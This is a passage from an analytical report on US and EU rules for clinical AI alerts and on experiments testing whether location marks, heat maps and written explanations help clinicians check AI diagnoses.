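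Aidoc's timing evidence is more limited than Viz.ai's. Aidoc reported that its software took 10.4 seconds on average to produce a notification, comparable to the earlier version. This doesn't show how much sooner a radiologist opens the scan, but under the 510(k) route Aidoc mainly had to show equivalence.

### When a clinician must be able to review the basis

Congress took a different approach to software that works from records. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, CDS software is not a medical device if it meets four criteria:

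1. It does not analyze medical images, or signals such as an ECG tracing.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that he or she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

Imaging alerts fail criterion 1. ContaCT could mark every artery and explain every measurement, and it would still be a device. For everything else, a great deal depends on what counts as being able to review the basis. The agency gives its interpretation in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that it issued on January 6 and reissued with a minor correction on January 29. It recommends that developers do four things to meet criterion 4:

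1. State the purpose of the product, who should use it and for which patients.
2. List the inputs the software needs, how to obtain them, why they are relevant and what quality of data it requires.
3. Describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm, including the general method, the data and the results of clinical studies.
4. Show, with the output, relevant information about this patient and anything unknown, such as missing or corrupted data.

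The FDA's guidance isn't binding, so developers may choose other methods. But the agency expects adequate background information even if the software is complex or proprietary. It also warns against overloading clinicians and wants the most useful details to come first. The law firm Covington regards this emphasis on usability as one of the main changes from the 2022 version.

A manual could cover the product's purpose, inputs and validation. This information helps a hospital decide whether to trust the product, and it resembles the "institutional explanations" that Theunissen and Browning propose. Only information about the individual patient can help a clinician verify the basis of a particular recommendation. The FDA adds that it is useful to show how the software applied its logic to the patient, such as which treatment guideline criteria the patient met.

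Two of the FDA's hypothetical examples show what it accepts and what it doesn't. In the accepted one, software uses the age and daily step count of a patient with chronic lung disease to list follow-up options, such as an office visit or a chest CT. The doctor sees the step count and its date, an explanation of how the algorithm uses it, and the patient's average next to those of similar patients. The software also points out data problems, such as days with no recorded steps. A doctor who disagreed with the list could probably find the reason for the disagreement within a few minutes.

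The example that fails is software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It reads the radiologist's report and the rest of the patient's record, but not the image, so it passes criterion 1. The decision isn't urgent. The developer states the purpose, the users and the patient population, and says that it trained the algorithm on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. The FDA still considers it a device, because the doctor cannot find out:

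- which information from the record or the report the software considered
- whether the developer kept the validation data separate from the development data, and how the cases were spread across sites, breast densities and ethnic groups
- which key variables influenced the recommendation

A large amount of training data does not make up for these gaps. The FDA's objection about key variables comes closest to requiring reasons for each output, but it is harder to satisfy than it sounds. In the intensive-care experiment by Rahman and colleagues, two explanation methods gave different top factors for the same correct alert, and a developer could have displayed either list.

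### Why urgent alerts fail whatever they disclose

The FDA considers software for a critical, time-sensitive decision unable to meet criterion 4, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis. The agency adds that urgency makes automation bias worse. Its examples of devices include software that analyzes a patient's information to detect a life-threatening condition "such as stroke or sepsis" and sends an alert. That description seems to fit all the sepsis models discussed so far, although the FDA names no products. The agency also treats software as a device if it uses hourly pulse and oxygen readings to warn that a patient is deteriorating.

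Changing only the time frame of a prediction can bring a product under FDA oversight. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that predicts a patient's future risk of a heart attack or similar event from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicted an event within the next 24 hours, it would be a device that the agency intends to oversee. Covington notes that the FDA has not explained when a decision becomes time-critical. The 2022 guidance excluded urgent uses under criterion 3, and the 2026 version mostly moves the exclusion to criterion 4 without changing the result.

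Clinicians can check some parts of an alert's basis quickly, though the FDA treats the review as one long task. The agency is right that a nurse with a deteriorating patient won't read a validation study. But if the screen showed temperature as the main contributor to a sepsis score, the nurse could notice within seconds that a mistyped temperature had raised it. Many sepsis alerts also arrive hours before the predicted event, which leaves time for more than a quick check.

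The developer of the mammogram software could qualify for the exclusion from device regulation by disclosing more, but a sepsis alert would remain a regulated device even if its developer disclosed everything. Criterion 4 therefore gives developers no incentive to show the basis of the alerts that clinicians have least time to check.

### Review by the FDA in place of review by the clinician

Software that fails criterion 4 is a medical device. It can still be sold legally, but the developer of a new product of any significant risk usually has to satisfy the FDA first. The law in effect requires that either the clinician or the FDA be able to examine the product. If the clinician can review the basis, the FDA doesn't regulate the software as a device; otherwise, the FDA's premarket review partly replaces the clinician's.

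FDA review can only partly replace a clinician's own check of an alert. The agency examines how the software performed on a set of test cases, which is the kind of evidence that supporters of Holm's Validation View consider sufficient, but it cannot check whether a particular alert is correct. Regulating the software as a device also doesn't require the developer to show the clinician the missing basis, and for imaging triage software the regulation prevents the developer from showing it.

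In October 2025, Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to give up some of this review for triage software (CADt) and the three classes of software that mark or assess findings. Under the proposal, a company with one clearance could have sold similar products without a new 510(k) submission. For triage software, the earlier clearance had to be for triage software too. In return, the company would have had to monitor its products after sale, train users and meet transparency requirements.

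When the FDA (2025) published the petition for comment, it said that it normally considers, among other factors, whether users can readily detect changes in the device, "by visual examination or other means", before the changes cause harm. For AI software, this amounts to asking whether clinicians can verify it themselves. Harrison.ai argued that they can, because licensed radiologists look at the images that accompany the software's output.

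The FDA rejected this argument when it refused the petition on April 1, 2026. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the agency said a patient's true condition may not be known before a wrong output leads to a misdiagnosis. It gave the example of a screening mammogram, where a doctor often can't tell for certain whether the software is right without a biopsy. A radiologist who looks at the image can compare the software's output with their own opinion, but not with a confirmed diagnosis.

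The FDA's 2026 argument is in tension with its ContaCT decision, in which it assumed that a specialist could look at a flagged scan and disregard a false alert. The two positions are partly compatible, because a blocked artery is usually visible on a good scan, whereas a cancer may need a biopsy, and because one wrong alert is easier to notice than a slight decline in the software after an update. If an update lowered ContaCT's specificity from 90% to 85%, a specialist would see five more false alerts for every 100 healthy scans, and might well attribute them to chance. Still, the 2026 argument describes more realistically what a clinician can learn from looking at images.

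The FDA's review record gave it further grounds. Over several years, it had put every submission under one product code for detection or diagnosis software on hold, in each case partly because of problems with performance testing or its results. Many of those companies already had a clearance for similar software, so an earlier clearance did not guarantee that a company's next test would be sound. Harrison.ai suggests instead that if every submission fails at first, the FDA should reconsider its requirements. Both interpretations of the record are possible, but neither supports leaving the testing to radiologists.

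Most of the more than 45 comments opposed the petition. The American College of Radiology reported members' worries that the exemption would shift the work of checking software to hospitals, though it didn't ask the FDA to refuse the petition outright. Medical practices receive no dedicated payment for that work, and most radiology practices, especially small ones, may lack the resources to verify a product's performance independently. The college also noted that the summaries published with each 510(k) clearance are the main public source of information about these products. Without the submissions, practices would have had even less information when choosing software.

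The FDA suggested that companies use predetermined change control plans instead. The company describes future updates in the plan, the FDA reviews it, and the company can then make those updates without a new submission. Harrison.ai welcomes the idea but says it doesn't solve the problem of bringing to the US market software that looks for many findings at once.

### Source attributes in health-record software

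Another US agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), certifies the electronic record systems in which many sepsis alerts appear. ONC (2024) revised its requirements for decision support in a rule known as HTI-1. Since January 2025, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), certified software that offers a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to make 31 "source attributes" available to users. They include who built the tool and who paid for it, its intended patients, its known risks, its training data, how well it performs, and how the developer maintains it.

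ONC calls this information a "model card", and it is similar to the one-page sheet that the Duke team wrote for Sepsis Watch. A nurse who read all 31 attributes would still not know why an alert had fired for a particular patient. The nurse might not have access to them either, since Healthcare Dive reported that HTI-1 required developers to give access to "a limited set of identified users".

The duty to provide source attributes ends around the turn of the year, because ONC is dropping the model cards. In December 2025, ONC proposed a deregulatory rule, HTI-5, that would remove the model cards and 34 of its 60 certification criteria. Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that the final version, announced on October 26, 2026, removes only 14 criteria and revises seven. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut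 $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that it still drops the model cards. The rule takes effect 60 days after its publication on October 28, with a few parts following on January 1, 2027 (ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, 2026).

When ONC proposed the change, it cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. The first reason is weak because the requirement had been in force for less than a year at the time, which left little time to demonstrate utility. The people in a hospital who choose a sepsis model and set its threshold need to know how it performed and on which patients. They were more likely to read a model card than busy clinicians, who were unlikely to consult one during a shift.

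Developers can still publish this information voluntarily, and large hospitals can insist on it in contracts, though small ones have less bargaining power. The change matters most for alert-only systems, whose users have little other information for judging an alert. For a predictive tool that the FDA has never reviewed, the source attributes were probably the main federal guarantee that anyone at the hospital could see how accurate it had been.

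### Transparency and oversight in the European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI medical devices that need an independent assessment before sale. Most diagnostic software falls into this group. The Act does not prohibit location marks or offer an exemption in return for disclosure.

Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances in which it may cause harm. They must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". An alert-only product with a thorough manual could probably comply, because the article doesn't clearly require a reason for each alert.

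Article 14, on human oversight, requires developers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. Doctors can already disregard a sepsis alert, and a right to override it doesn't help them decide when to do so unless they can also check the alert. The duty to enable correct interpretation might, on a strict reading, require developers to provide a way to check alerts, but training and a manual would satisfy a lenient reading.

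The Act as adopted applies these duties to medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until the supporting technical standards are ready, or until August 2, 2028 at the latest.

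## Experiments that show or hide where the finding is

A location mark could make an alert quicker to check, but it could also lead the reader to examine the rest of the scan less carefully.

To isolate the effect of marking where a finding is, researchers have to compare giving clinicians only the AI's conclusion, as in an alert-only system, with giving them the same conclusion and its location. Three teams have done this, one with brain scans and two with chest X-rays. Others have compared reading marked scans with reading scans without AI, which mixes the effect of the mark with the effect of the advice, or have given every reader a written diagnosis.

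### Rejecting correct advice

Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, asked 125 people from ten countries to look for intracranial hemorrhage (bleeding inside the skull) in the head CT scans of 50 patients. Each participant reviewed all 50 cases three times, in separate sessions and in random order, once without AI, once with only the AI's prediction, and once with the prediction and annotations on the scan. The prediction-only session is a true alert-only condition. *The Lancet Digital Health* published the final paper in 2026. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports that 50 of the participants were radiologists and 75 were other doctors or trainees, and that the AI was right in 80% of cases.

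Participants lost more accuracy by rejecting correct predictions than by accepting wrong ones. They tended to reject correct predictions when they were unsure about the case. Annotations reduced these rejections and improved accuracy and confidence most on difficult scans that showed bleeding. The drop in rejections must be compared with showing the prediction alone, because nobody can reject a prediction they haven't received. This is the most direct evidence so far that leaving out the location hurts performance.

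The main figure in Yesil's summary combines the benefit of being told the right answer with the benefit of seeing where the finding is. With correct, annotated advice, the odds of a right diagnosis were 1.84 times the odds without AI (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28). A reader who gets 80% of cases right alone would get 88% right at those odds. Participants also rated annotated predictions as more useful than bare ones, though by only 0.12 points, and the novices valued the annotations most.

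The finding that rejection does more harm depends partly on how accurate the AI was. Each participant got 40 correct predictions and 10 wrong ones per session, so there were four times as many chances to reject good advice as to accept bad advice. Someone who rejected 15% of the correct predictions and accepted half of the wrong ones would make six wrong rejections and five wrong acceptances, even though their error rate was more than three times higher on the wrong predictions. With a stroke alert that is right half the time, the chances for each error would be equal. For the Houston sepsis alerts, of which one in thirteen was right within six hours, a clinician has twelve chances to accept a wrong alert for each chance to reject a correct one.

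*Calibrating Reliance* reports the same pattern among over 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings, including knee MRI scans and ECGs. Participants made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice. Their average accuracy rose by only two percentage points, and ignoring the AI was the more common and more damaging error. This design probably favors rejecting the advice, because people who have already committed to an answer may be especially slow to give it up.

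### Wrong advice with and without a location

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, ran an earlier and much smaller experiment that also had a true alert-only condition. Six radiologists at one US site read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart, and decided each time whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half the X-rays showed lung cancer. The analysis excludes one radiologist, who realized the cover story was false.

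There was no real AI. The researchers chose a label for each X-ray, "Abnormal" or "Normal", and made 12 of the 90 labels wrong. In the first session the radiologists saw no labels. In the next two they saw the label alone. The experimenter told them in one of these sessions that the AI's result would stay in the patient's file, and in the other that it would not. In the last session the result stayed in the file and a box surrounded the suspicious region whenever the label was "Abnormal". These are the error rates on the 12 X-rays with wrong labels:

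| | No AI | Label only, kept | Label only, deleted | Label and box, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cancers (4 X-rays wrongly labeled "Normal") | 2.7% | 33.0% | 26.7% | 20.7% |
| False alarms (8 X-rays wrongly labeled "Abnormal") | 51.4% | 86.0% | 80.5% | 80.5% |

Radiologists who almost always caught the four cancers on their own missed up to a third of them when the AI wrongly labeled them "Normal". The box seems to have helped, since misses fell from 33.0% without it to 20.7% with it (p = 0.04). When the AI was right about a cancer, the radiologists also caught it more often with the box.

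However, the box cannot have helped with the missed cancers by showing radiologists where to look, because X-rays labeled "Normal" had no box. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on the other X-rays saved the radiologists effort, leaving them more energy to search the unmarked ones. Familiarity may be a simpler explanation, because the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists were seeing the same 90 X-rays for the fourth time. The sample is also small. Five readers and four cancers make 20 readings per session, so the gap between 33% and 21% is only two or three readings.

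The difference between kept and deleted results is just as small. False alarms were more common when the radiologists thought the AI's result would stay on file (86.0% against 80.5%, p = 0.03). Bernstein and colleagues think, plausibly, that radiologists are less willing to contradict an AI when the disagreement is on record. Missed cancers were also more common, but that difference could be chance.

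Three years later, Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) reported a bigger experiment on wrong advice in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*. The 56 participants, who ranged from medical students to attending physicians, judged whether each of 24 chest X-rays showed pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). The AI's advice was right for 18 of the X-rays and wrong for six. Half of the participants saw only the advice, which is again a true alert-only condition. The other half could also open a card that named a region to check and the signs to look for there. The card did not mark the image.

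When the advice was wrong, people who had access to the card looked back and forth between the advice and the X-ray 8.5 times per case, compared with 6.0 times in the other group. They correctly rejected 56.5% of the wrong advice, compared with 51.2%. Han and colleagues rightly don't treat this difference as evidence of better diagnosis. The task was yes-or-no, so both groups did little better than guessing when the AI was wrong. The card also seemed to reduce how often people accepted wrong advice without any recorded check, from 37.5% to 31.0%, but opening the card counted as a check, which biases the comparison in favor of the group that had it.

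The card may have had so little effect because fluid usually collects at the bottom of the chest, where any trained reader looks first. A hint about the region should help more with a small clot or bleed that could be almost anywhere. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which heat maps had a larger effect, roughly halving the rate at which radiologists followed wrong advice.

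### Advice that already includes a diagnosis

Two other experiments with chest X-rays only approximate an alert-only system, because every participant got a written diagnosis. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, recruited 223 physicians in the US and Canada, 106 of them radiologists and 117 in internal or emergency medicine. Each physician read eight X-rays with written findings and a suggested diagnosis, and also saw arrows pointing to the relevant area on four of them. The analysis covers six of the eight cases.

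The arrows raised the non-radiologists' accuracy by 5.7 percentage points. The radiologists' accuracy rose by 3.4 points, which could be chance. Non-radiologists who saw arrows and advice labeled as coming from an AI were right 86.8% of the time, close to the 88.0% for radiologists who saw no arrows and believed the advice came from a human colleague. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may not have needed arrows because they could already tell from the written findings where to look. On one harder case, the arrows seemed to help the radiologists too.

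The advice in this experiment was always correct, so participants were accurate whenever they agreed with it. An arrow would raise their scores whether it helped them check the diagnosis or merely made the diagnosis more convincing, so the scores cannot show which happened. The second effect is plausible because in an earlier experiment with the same materials, reported in *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), physicians often failed to reject inaccurate advice.

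In a 2022 online experiment, 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays and then saw the diagnoses of a simulated AI assistant, which were right for six X-rays and wrong for two. Some physicians saw a local explanation, a box around the region behind the diagnosis. The rest saw a global explanation, which placed the patient's X-ray next to a typical example of the suggested disease.

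When the AI was right, physicians with the box reached the correct diagnosis 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those with the typical example. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%. The second difference could easily be due to chance, but neither group resisted wrong advice well. If both differences are real, the box raises accuracy by 7.5 points when the AI is right and lowers it by 2.5 points when the AI is wrong, so it would be the better choice if the AI were right more than a quarter of the time.

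The box also helped the two professions in different circumstances. Radiologists benefited from it when the assistant reported low confidence in its diagnosis, and the other physicians when it reported high confidence. Perhaps the radiologists needed help only with the doubtful cases, while the others could make use of a box only when it was precise. (The researchers drew tighter boxes for high-confidence advice.)

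Physicians who saw the box spent less time considering the advice and were quicker to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers call this "simple trust" and describe it as reliance without verification. A physician who agrees sooner may have checked the marked spot efficiently or may have taken the box as proof.

Unlike these experiments, the later brain-scan study included both a bare prediction and wrong advice in the same design, and the annotations still helped. It also supports the observation that people without radiology training value annotations more.

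### Unmarked cancers and narrower attention

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) studied attention directly by tracking the eyes of ten readers from England's breast screening program, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers interpreted 60 mammograms without AI, then read the same 60 six weeks later with a commercial product that scores suspicious regions out of 100 and marks those that score 10 or more. The researchers deliberately included 14 cases in which the AI had failed to flag the cancer and another 14 in which it had marked something harmless.

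Missing marks harmed the readers' performance most. The median reader found 71% of the 14 unflagged cancers without AI but 39% with it. The readers had seen all these mammograms before, so practice should, if anything, have raised the figure with AI. Bernstein and colleagues cite an older mammography experiment with a similar result. When the software missed a cancer, 21% of the readers using it reported a cancer, compared with 46% of a separate group reading without it.

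Readers raised fewer false alarms when they saw the AI's false marks. On the 14 harmless cases, median specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which the AI made three false marks, two with a score of 35 and one with a score of 10. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it without AI, but only two did when they could see the AI's marks.

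This result seems to support the idea that a marked spot is easy to check and dismiss, but Bernstein's result counts against it. When the AI raised a false alarm and put a box around the spot, Bernstein's radiologists wrongly reported an abnormality 80.5% of the time, compared with 51.4% without AI. The scores may explain the difference. A score of 10 or 35 out of 100 suggests that the marked region is probably harmless, whereas a box under the word "Abnormal" does not. The mammography readers were also doing a task they do for a living, and they got a second look at every case.

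The changes in visual search were statistically detectable but small. On cancers the AI failed to flag, readers' eyes settled on 0.44 points per second, down from 0.47. On cases with false marks, each pause lasted 0.54 seconds on average, down from 0.56. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that correct AI output changed neither measure. The Nottingham team interprets the lower rate on unflagged cancers as a sign of reduced search effort.

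That is probably only part of the explanation. A 6% drop in how often the eyes settle seems too small to make readers miss nearly half of the cancers they would otherwise have found. Some readers may have looked straight at a cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it. An average over the whole image can't distinguish this error from a failure to look. The two errors need different remedies, because telling readers to search the whole breast would not help someone who had already seen the lesion.

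Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, found a clearer narrowing of attention. Twelve radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, both with and without AI marks. With the marks, they looked closely at 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%, and spent 5.4 seconds looking at the lesion instead of 4.4. *Sharper screening AI boosts radiologist accuracy and focus* adds that the radiologists tended to cover more of the breast before they switched the marks on.

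Their overall accuracy still improved, with the average AUROC rising from 0.93 to 0.97. Sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2% and specificity from 89.0% to 91.1%, though either change alone could be due to chance. This set of cases wasn't loaded with AI errors as Taib's was, so it gives a better idea of the net effect. Narrower attention seems to hurt readers' detection mainly on cancers that the AI misses, and this loss is smaller than their gain on the ones it finds.

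But location marks don't always come with fewer false alarms. Novak (2026) tested software that lists the abnormalities in a head CT scan and marks where they are. Thirty NHS readers, including emergency clinicians and radiographers, reviewed 150 scans with and without it. With the software, their sensitivity for critical abnormalities rose from 82.8% to 89.7%, but their specificity fell from 84.5% to 78.9%.

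These comparisons between marked and unaided reading cannot show that the marks themselves narrowed readers' attention. The same limit applies to *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans with and without AI annotations. The readers may have been less careful because an AI had already checked the scan. Bernstein's results suggest this, since a false "Normal" with no mark raised the share of missed cancers from 2.7% to about 30%.

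This matters for the US ban on marks in triage software. If readers relax because there is no warning, leaving out the marks doesn't protect patients whose disease the software misses. An alert-only system would create the same risk each time it gave no alert, although the absence of an alert is probably less persuasive than an experimenter reading the word "Normal" aloud.

### Time spent checking

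The case for marks rests partly on speed, and here the experiments are disappointing.

| Experiment | Comparison | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Brain scans (Yesil) | Correct, annotated advice against no AI | 1.8 seconds shorter, which could be chance |
| Mammograms (Gommers and colleagues) | AI marks against no AI | 30.8 against 29.4 seconds, which could be chance |
| Mammograms (AuntMinnie, on Taib's study) | Four or more marks against none | 34 against 25 seconds |
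| Chest X-rays (Han and colleagues) | Region card against bare advice, when the advice was wrong | 5.1 against 4.3 seconds looking at the image |

The mammograms with four or more marks may also have been more complicated, so the marks may not account for all nine extra seconds. Bernstein's team and the 2023 arrow experiment didn't measure reading time. The only clear time saving comes from the 2022 online experiment. Even there, the box was faster than a side-by-side comparison with another patient's X-ray, which takes a while to study.

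Marks didn't get radiologists to look at the lesion sooner either. In the study by Gommers and colleagues, they first looked at it after 3.8 seconds with AI and 3.4 seconds without it, a difference that could be chance. Experienced readers evidently find most suspicious areas within a few seconds. With the marks, they looked longer at the lesion once they had found it, so the marks improved accuracy rather than saving time.

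All of these participants also had to judge the whole image, and a mark cannot safely shorten that task. A specialist who gets a ContaCT alert on a phone only needs to know whether one artery is blocked, because a radiologist will read the full scan anyway. A mark on that artery could save the specialist much more time than it saved the mammography readers, but none of these experiments tested that task.

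## Experiments that show or hide the model's reasons

A location mark shows a clinician where to look, while an explanation of the model's reasoning might also show that the output is wrong. Clinicians who use an explanation to check the output should accept more correct outputs and fewer wrong ones. If clinicians instead accept more of both, the explanation has only made them more willing to agree.

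### How software produces reasons

Grad-CAM, one of the most common ways to draw a heat map, was designed for convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through layers of learned pattern detectors. Each detector in the last of these layers produces a coarse grid of numbers showing how strongly its pattern appears in each part of the image. Grad-CAM then works in four steps:

1. It calculates how much the score for a diagnosis, such as pneumonia, would change if each number in a grid rose slightly.
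2. It averages these sensitivities over the grid, which gives the detector a single weight.
3. It multiplies each grid by its weight, adds the grids together and sets any negative totals to zero.
4. It stretches the result to the size of the image and colors it.

If two detectors have weights of 2 and −1, the map lights up where their values are 0.5 and 0.2, because the total is 0.8. Where their values are 0.1 and 0.6, the total is −0.4 and the map stays blank, so the viewer never sees evidence against the diagnosis. The map is also blurry, because a typical final grid has seven cells on each side. Each cell covers about 2% of the image, so a single cell can include fluid, a rib and a wire. Some other methods are worse, because they mostly trace the edges in the picture and produce nearly the same map whatever the model has learned.

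Lists of influential variables often come from SHAP, which adapts a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff fairly among players. The software starts from the model's average prediction, reveals the patient's values one at a time and records how much each one changes the prediction. The size of each change depends on the order in which the values are revealed, so SHAP averages the changes over all possible orders.

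For example, suppose a sepsis model predicts an average risk of 5%. For one patient, it predicts 10% from the pulse alone, 15% from the lactate alone (a blood test that often rises in severe sepsis) and 30% from both. If the software reveals the pulse first, the pulse is credited with 5 points and the lactate with 20. If it reveals the lactate first, the lactate is credited with 10 and the pulse with 15. Averaging the two orders gives the pulse 10 points and the lactate 15, which add up to the patient's 25 points of extra risk.

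The list can mislead even though the arithmetic is exact. To predict from the pulse alone, the software has to fill in the lactate, typically with values from other patients, and may therefore test the model on combinations that no real patient has. If two variables carry nearly the same information, as two kidney tests do, one method may split the credit between them while another gives it all to one. This may partly explain why two methods named different top factors for the same alert in the intensive-care experiment by Rahman and colleagues. A high place on the list shows only that a variable moved the score. The review *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer* points out that explanations of this kind don't establish causes.

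### Heat maps compared with radiologists

In 2022, researchers compared seven heat-map methods with radiologists on chest X-rays, as Ridley reports in *Solving the 'black box'*. Two experienced radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, such as fluid around the lungs, and the researchers measured how well each method's highlighted area overlapped with these outlines. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings to set a human benchmark. All seven methods did worse than these three radiologists, and the closest, Grad-CAM, had an overlap that was 24% worse on average.

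The gap was widest for findings that were small or had complex shapes, which clinicians are most likely to need help with. Grad-CAM also located findings less accurately when the model was less confident.

A poor overlap can mean that the map misdescribes what the network used, or that the map is accurate and the network used something other than the disease. The comparison doesn't show which is the case, and a clinician looking at one map can't tell either. Pranav Rajpurkar, who led the research, concluded that such maps are "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions".

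### Written reasons for a skin diagnosis

Language models can put reasons into fluent sentences, which are easier to read than a heat map. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025; final version in *Nature Medicine*, August 2026) tested whether they are also easier to check in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. Participants viewed photographs of skin with one of four randomly assigned displays. One showed only the AI's diagnosis and its confidence. The other three added either a Grad-CAM heat map, three similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images.

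Xu and colleagues asked 153 primary care physicians to type up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs, with no medical history. The AI was right about 79% of the time. The physicians put the right diagnosis first in only 11.5% of cases without the AI, and their accuracy rose by 21.5 percentage points with it. The prediction alone helped most (25.8 points) and the written explanation least (17.7), although that difference could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy barely changed, whichever display they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected the physicians from bad advice.

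The evidence for that protection is weaker than it sounds. Each doctor saw two or three photographs on which the AI was wrong. At 11.5% accuracy, a doctor working alone would have made about 0.3 correct diagnoses on average, so accuracy had almost no room to fall. A doctor who switched from one wrong diagnosis to the AI's different wrong diagnosis would show no change in accuracy, despite being misled by the AI.

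The doctors also left a lot of good advice unused. With an AI that was right about four times in five, they ranked the right diagnosis first only a third of the time. They included it among their three diagnoses about 60% of the time, so they apparently often listed the AI's suggestion without ranking it first.

One benefit of the written explanations was that, among doctors who read them, the more confident ones tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI). This is useful because a doctor who knows when to be unsure can ask a dermatologist.

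The other main group, 623 members of the public, had to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person saw 12 photographs, and the AI was right on 10 of them. The table shows the change in participants' accuracy with each display, in percentage points.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
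| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Compared with the bare prediction, every kind of explanation was associated with a larger gain when the AI was right and a larger loss when it was wrong, as expected from persuasion. The written explanation had the largest effect in both directions, and its additional harm over the bare prediction was statistically significant (p = 0.035). When the AI was right, the written explanation's advantage over the other explanations was clearest for texts that dermatologists had rated as poor.

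This is unsurprising given how the researchers produced the text. They gave GPT-4V the photograph and a diagnosis made by a separate model, and asked it to explain the reason for the diagnosis concisely, listing only criteria it was certain of. GPT-4V had no access to the other model's calculations, so it wrote a justification for an answer it had been given. In one example, the diagnostic model mistook an abnormal but benign mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that one half of the mole did not match the other. Abnormal moles can be lopsided, so a lay person who checked this against the photograph could easily have agreed and still ended up with the wrong diagnosis.

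Expertise probably matters. Xu and colleagues also gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the doctors did, whether it was right or wrong. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, quotes Xu's interpretation that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, whereas a lay person uses the explanation to form an opinion. That is plausible for doctors in general, although most of the doctors in this experiment would have had the wrong diagnosis in mind.

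An alert usually arrives before the clinician has looked at the scan, which puts even an expert closer to a lay person's position. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's, but this is hard to arrange when the AI's alert is what brings them to the patient. Half of the experiment showed the AI's answer first, as an alert would. Final accuracy was about the same in either order. But among doctors who got written explanations, the share the researchers classed as fully deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's answer came first.

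That last figure should be read with caution because the researchers called doctors deferential if they got every photograph wrong that the AI got wrong. With two such photographs, a doctor who ignored the AI and had an accuracy of 11.5% would still meet that definition 78% of the time.

### Honest heat maps from a biased model

GPT-4V's explanations supported the AI's answer even when that answer was wrong. An earlier experiment instead tested explanations that showed the model was unsound. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants for *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. According to The Hospitalist, the participants came from 13 US states, and 226 saw the AI's predictions with explanations while 231 saw only the predictions.

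The participants read descriptions of real patients with respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI, they were right about 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised that by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and 4.4 points with them, so the heat maps added only 1.5 points.

The researchers also deliberately built biased models, including one that rated pneumonia as likely whenever a patient was 80 or older. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the team trained a model to predict age from the X-ray and presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, well away from the lungs. Biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage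 points, and the heat maps did not help them recover it.

This result is a serious problem for explanations because the error should have been easy to spot. Pneumonia is a disease of the lungs, and the map highlighted bones. Anyone who noticed this and ignored the prediction would have returned to the baseline accuracy of 73%. Jabbour says clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. Many participants may not have known what the colors meant, or may have assumed there was a good reason for the software to use the bones. Probably few of them were radiologists, who might have done better.

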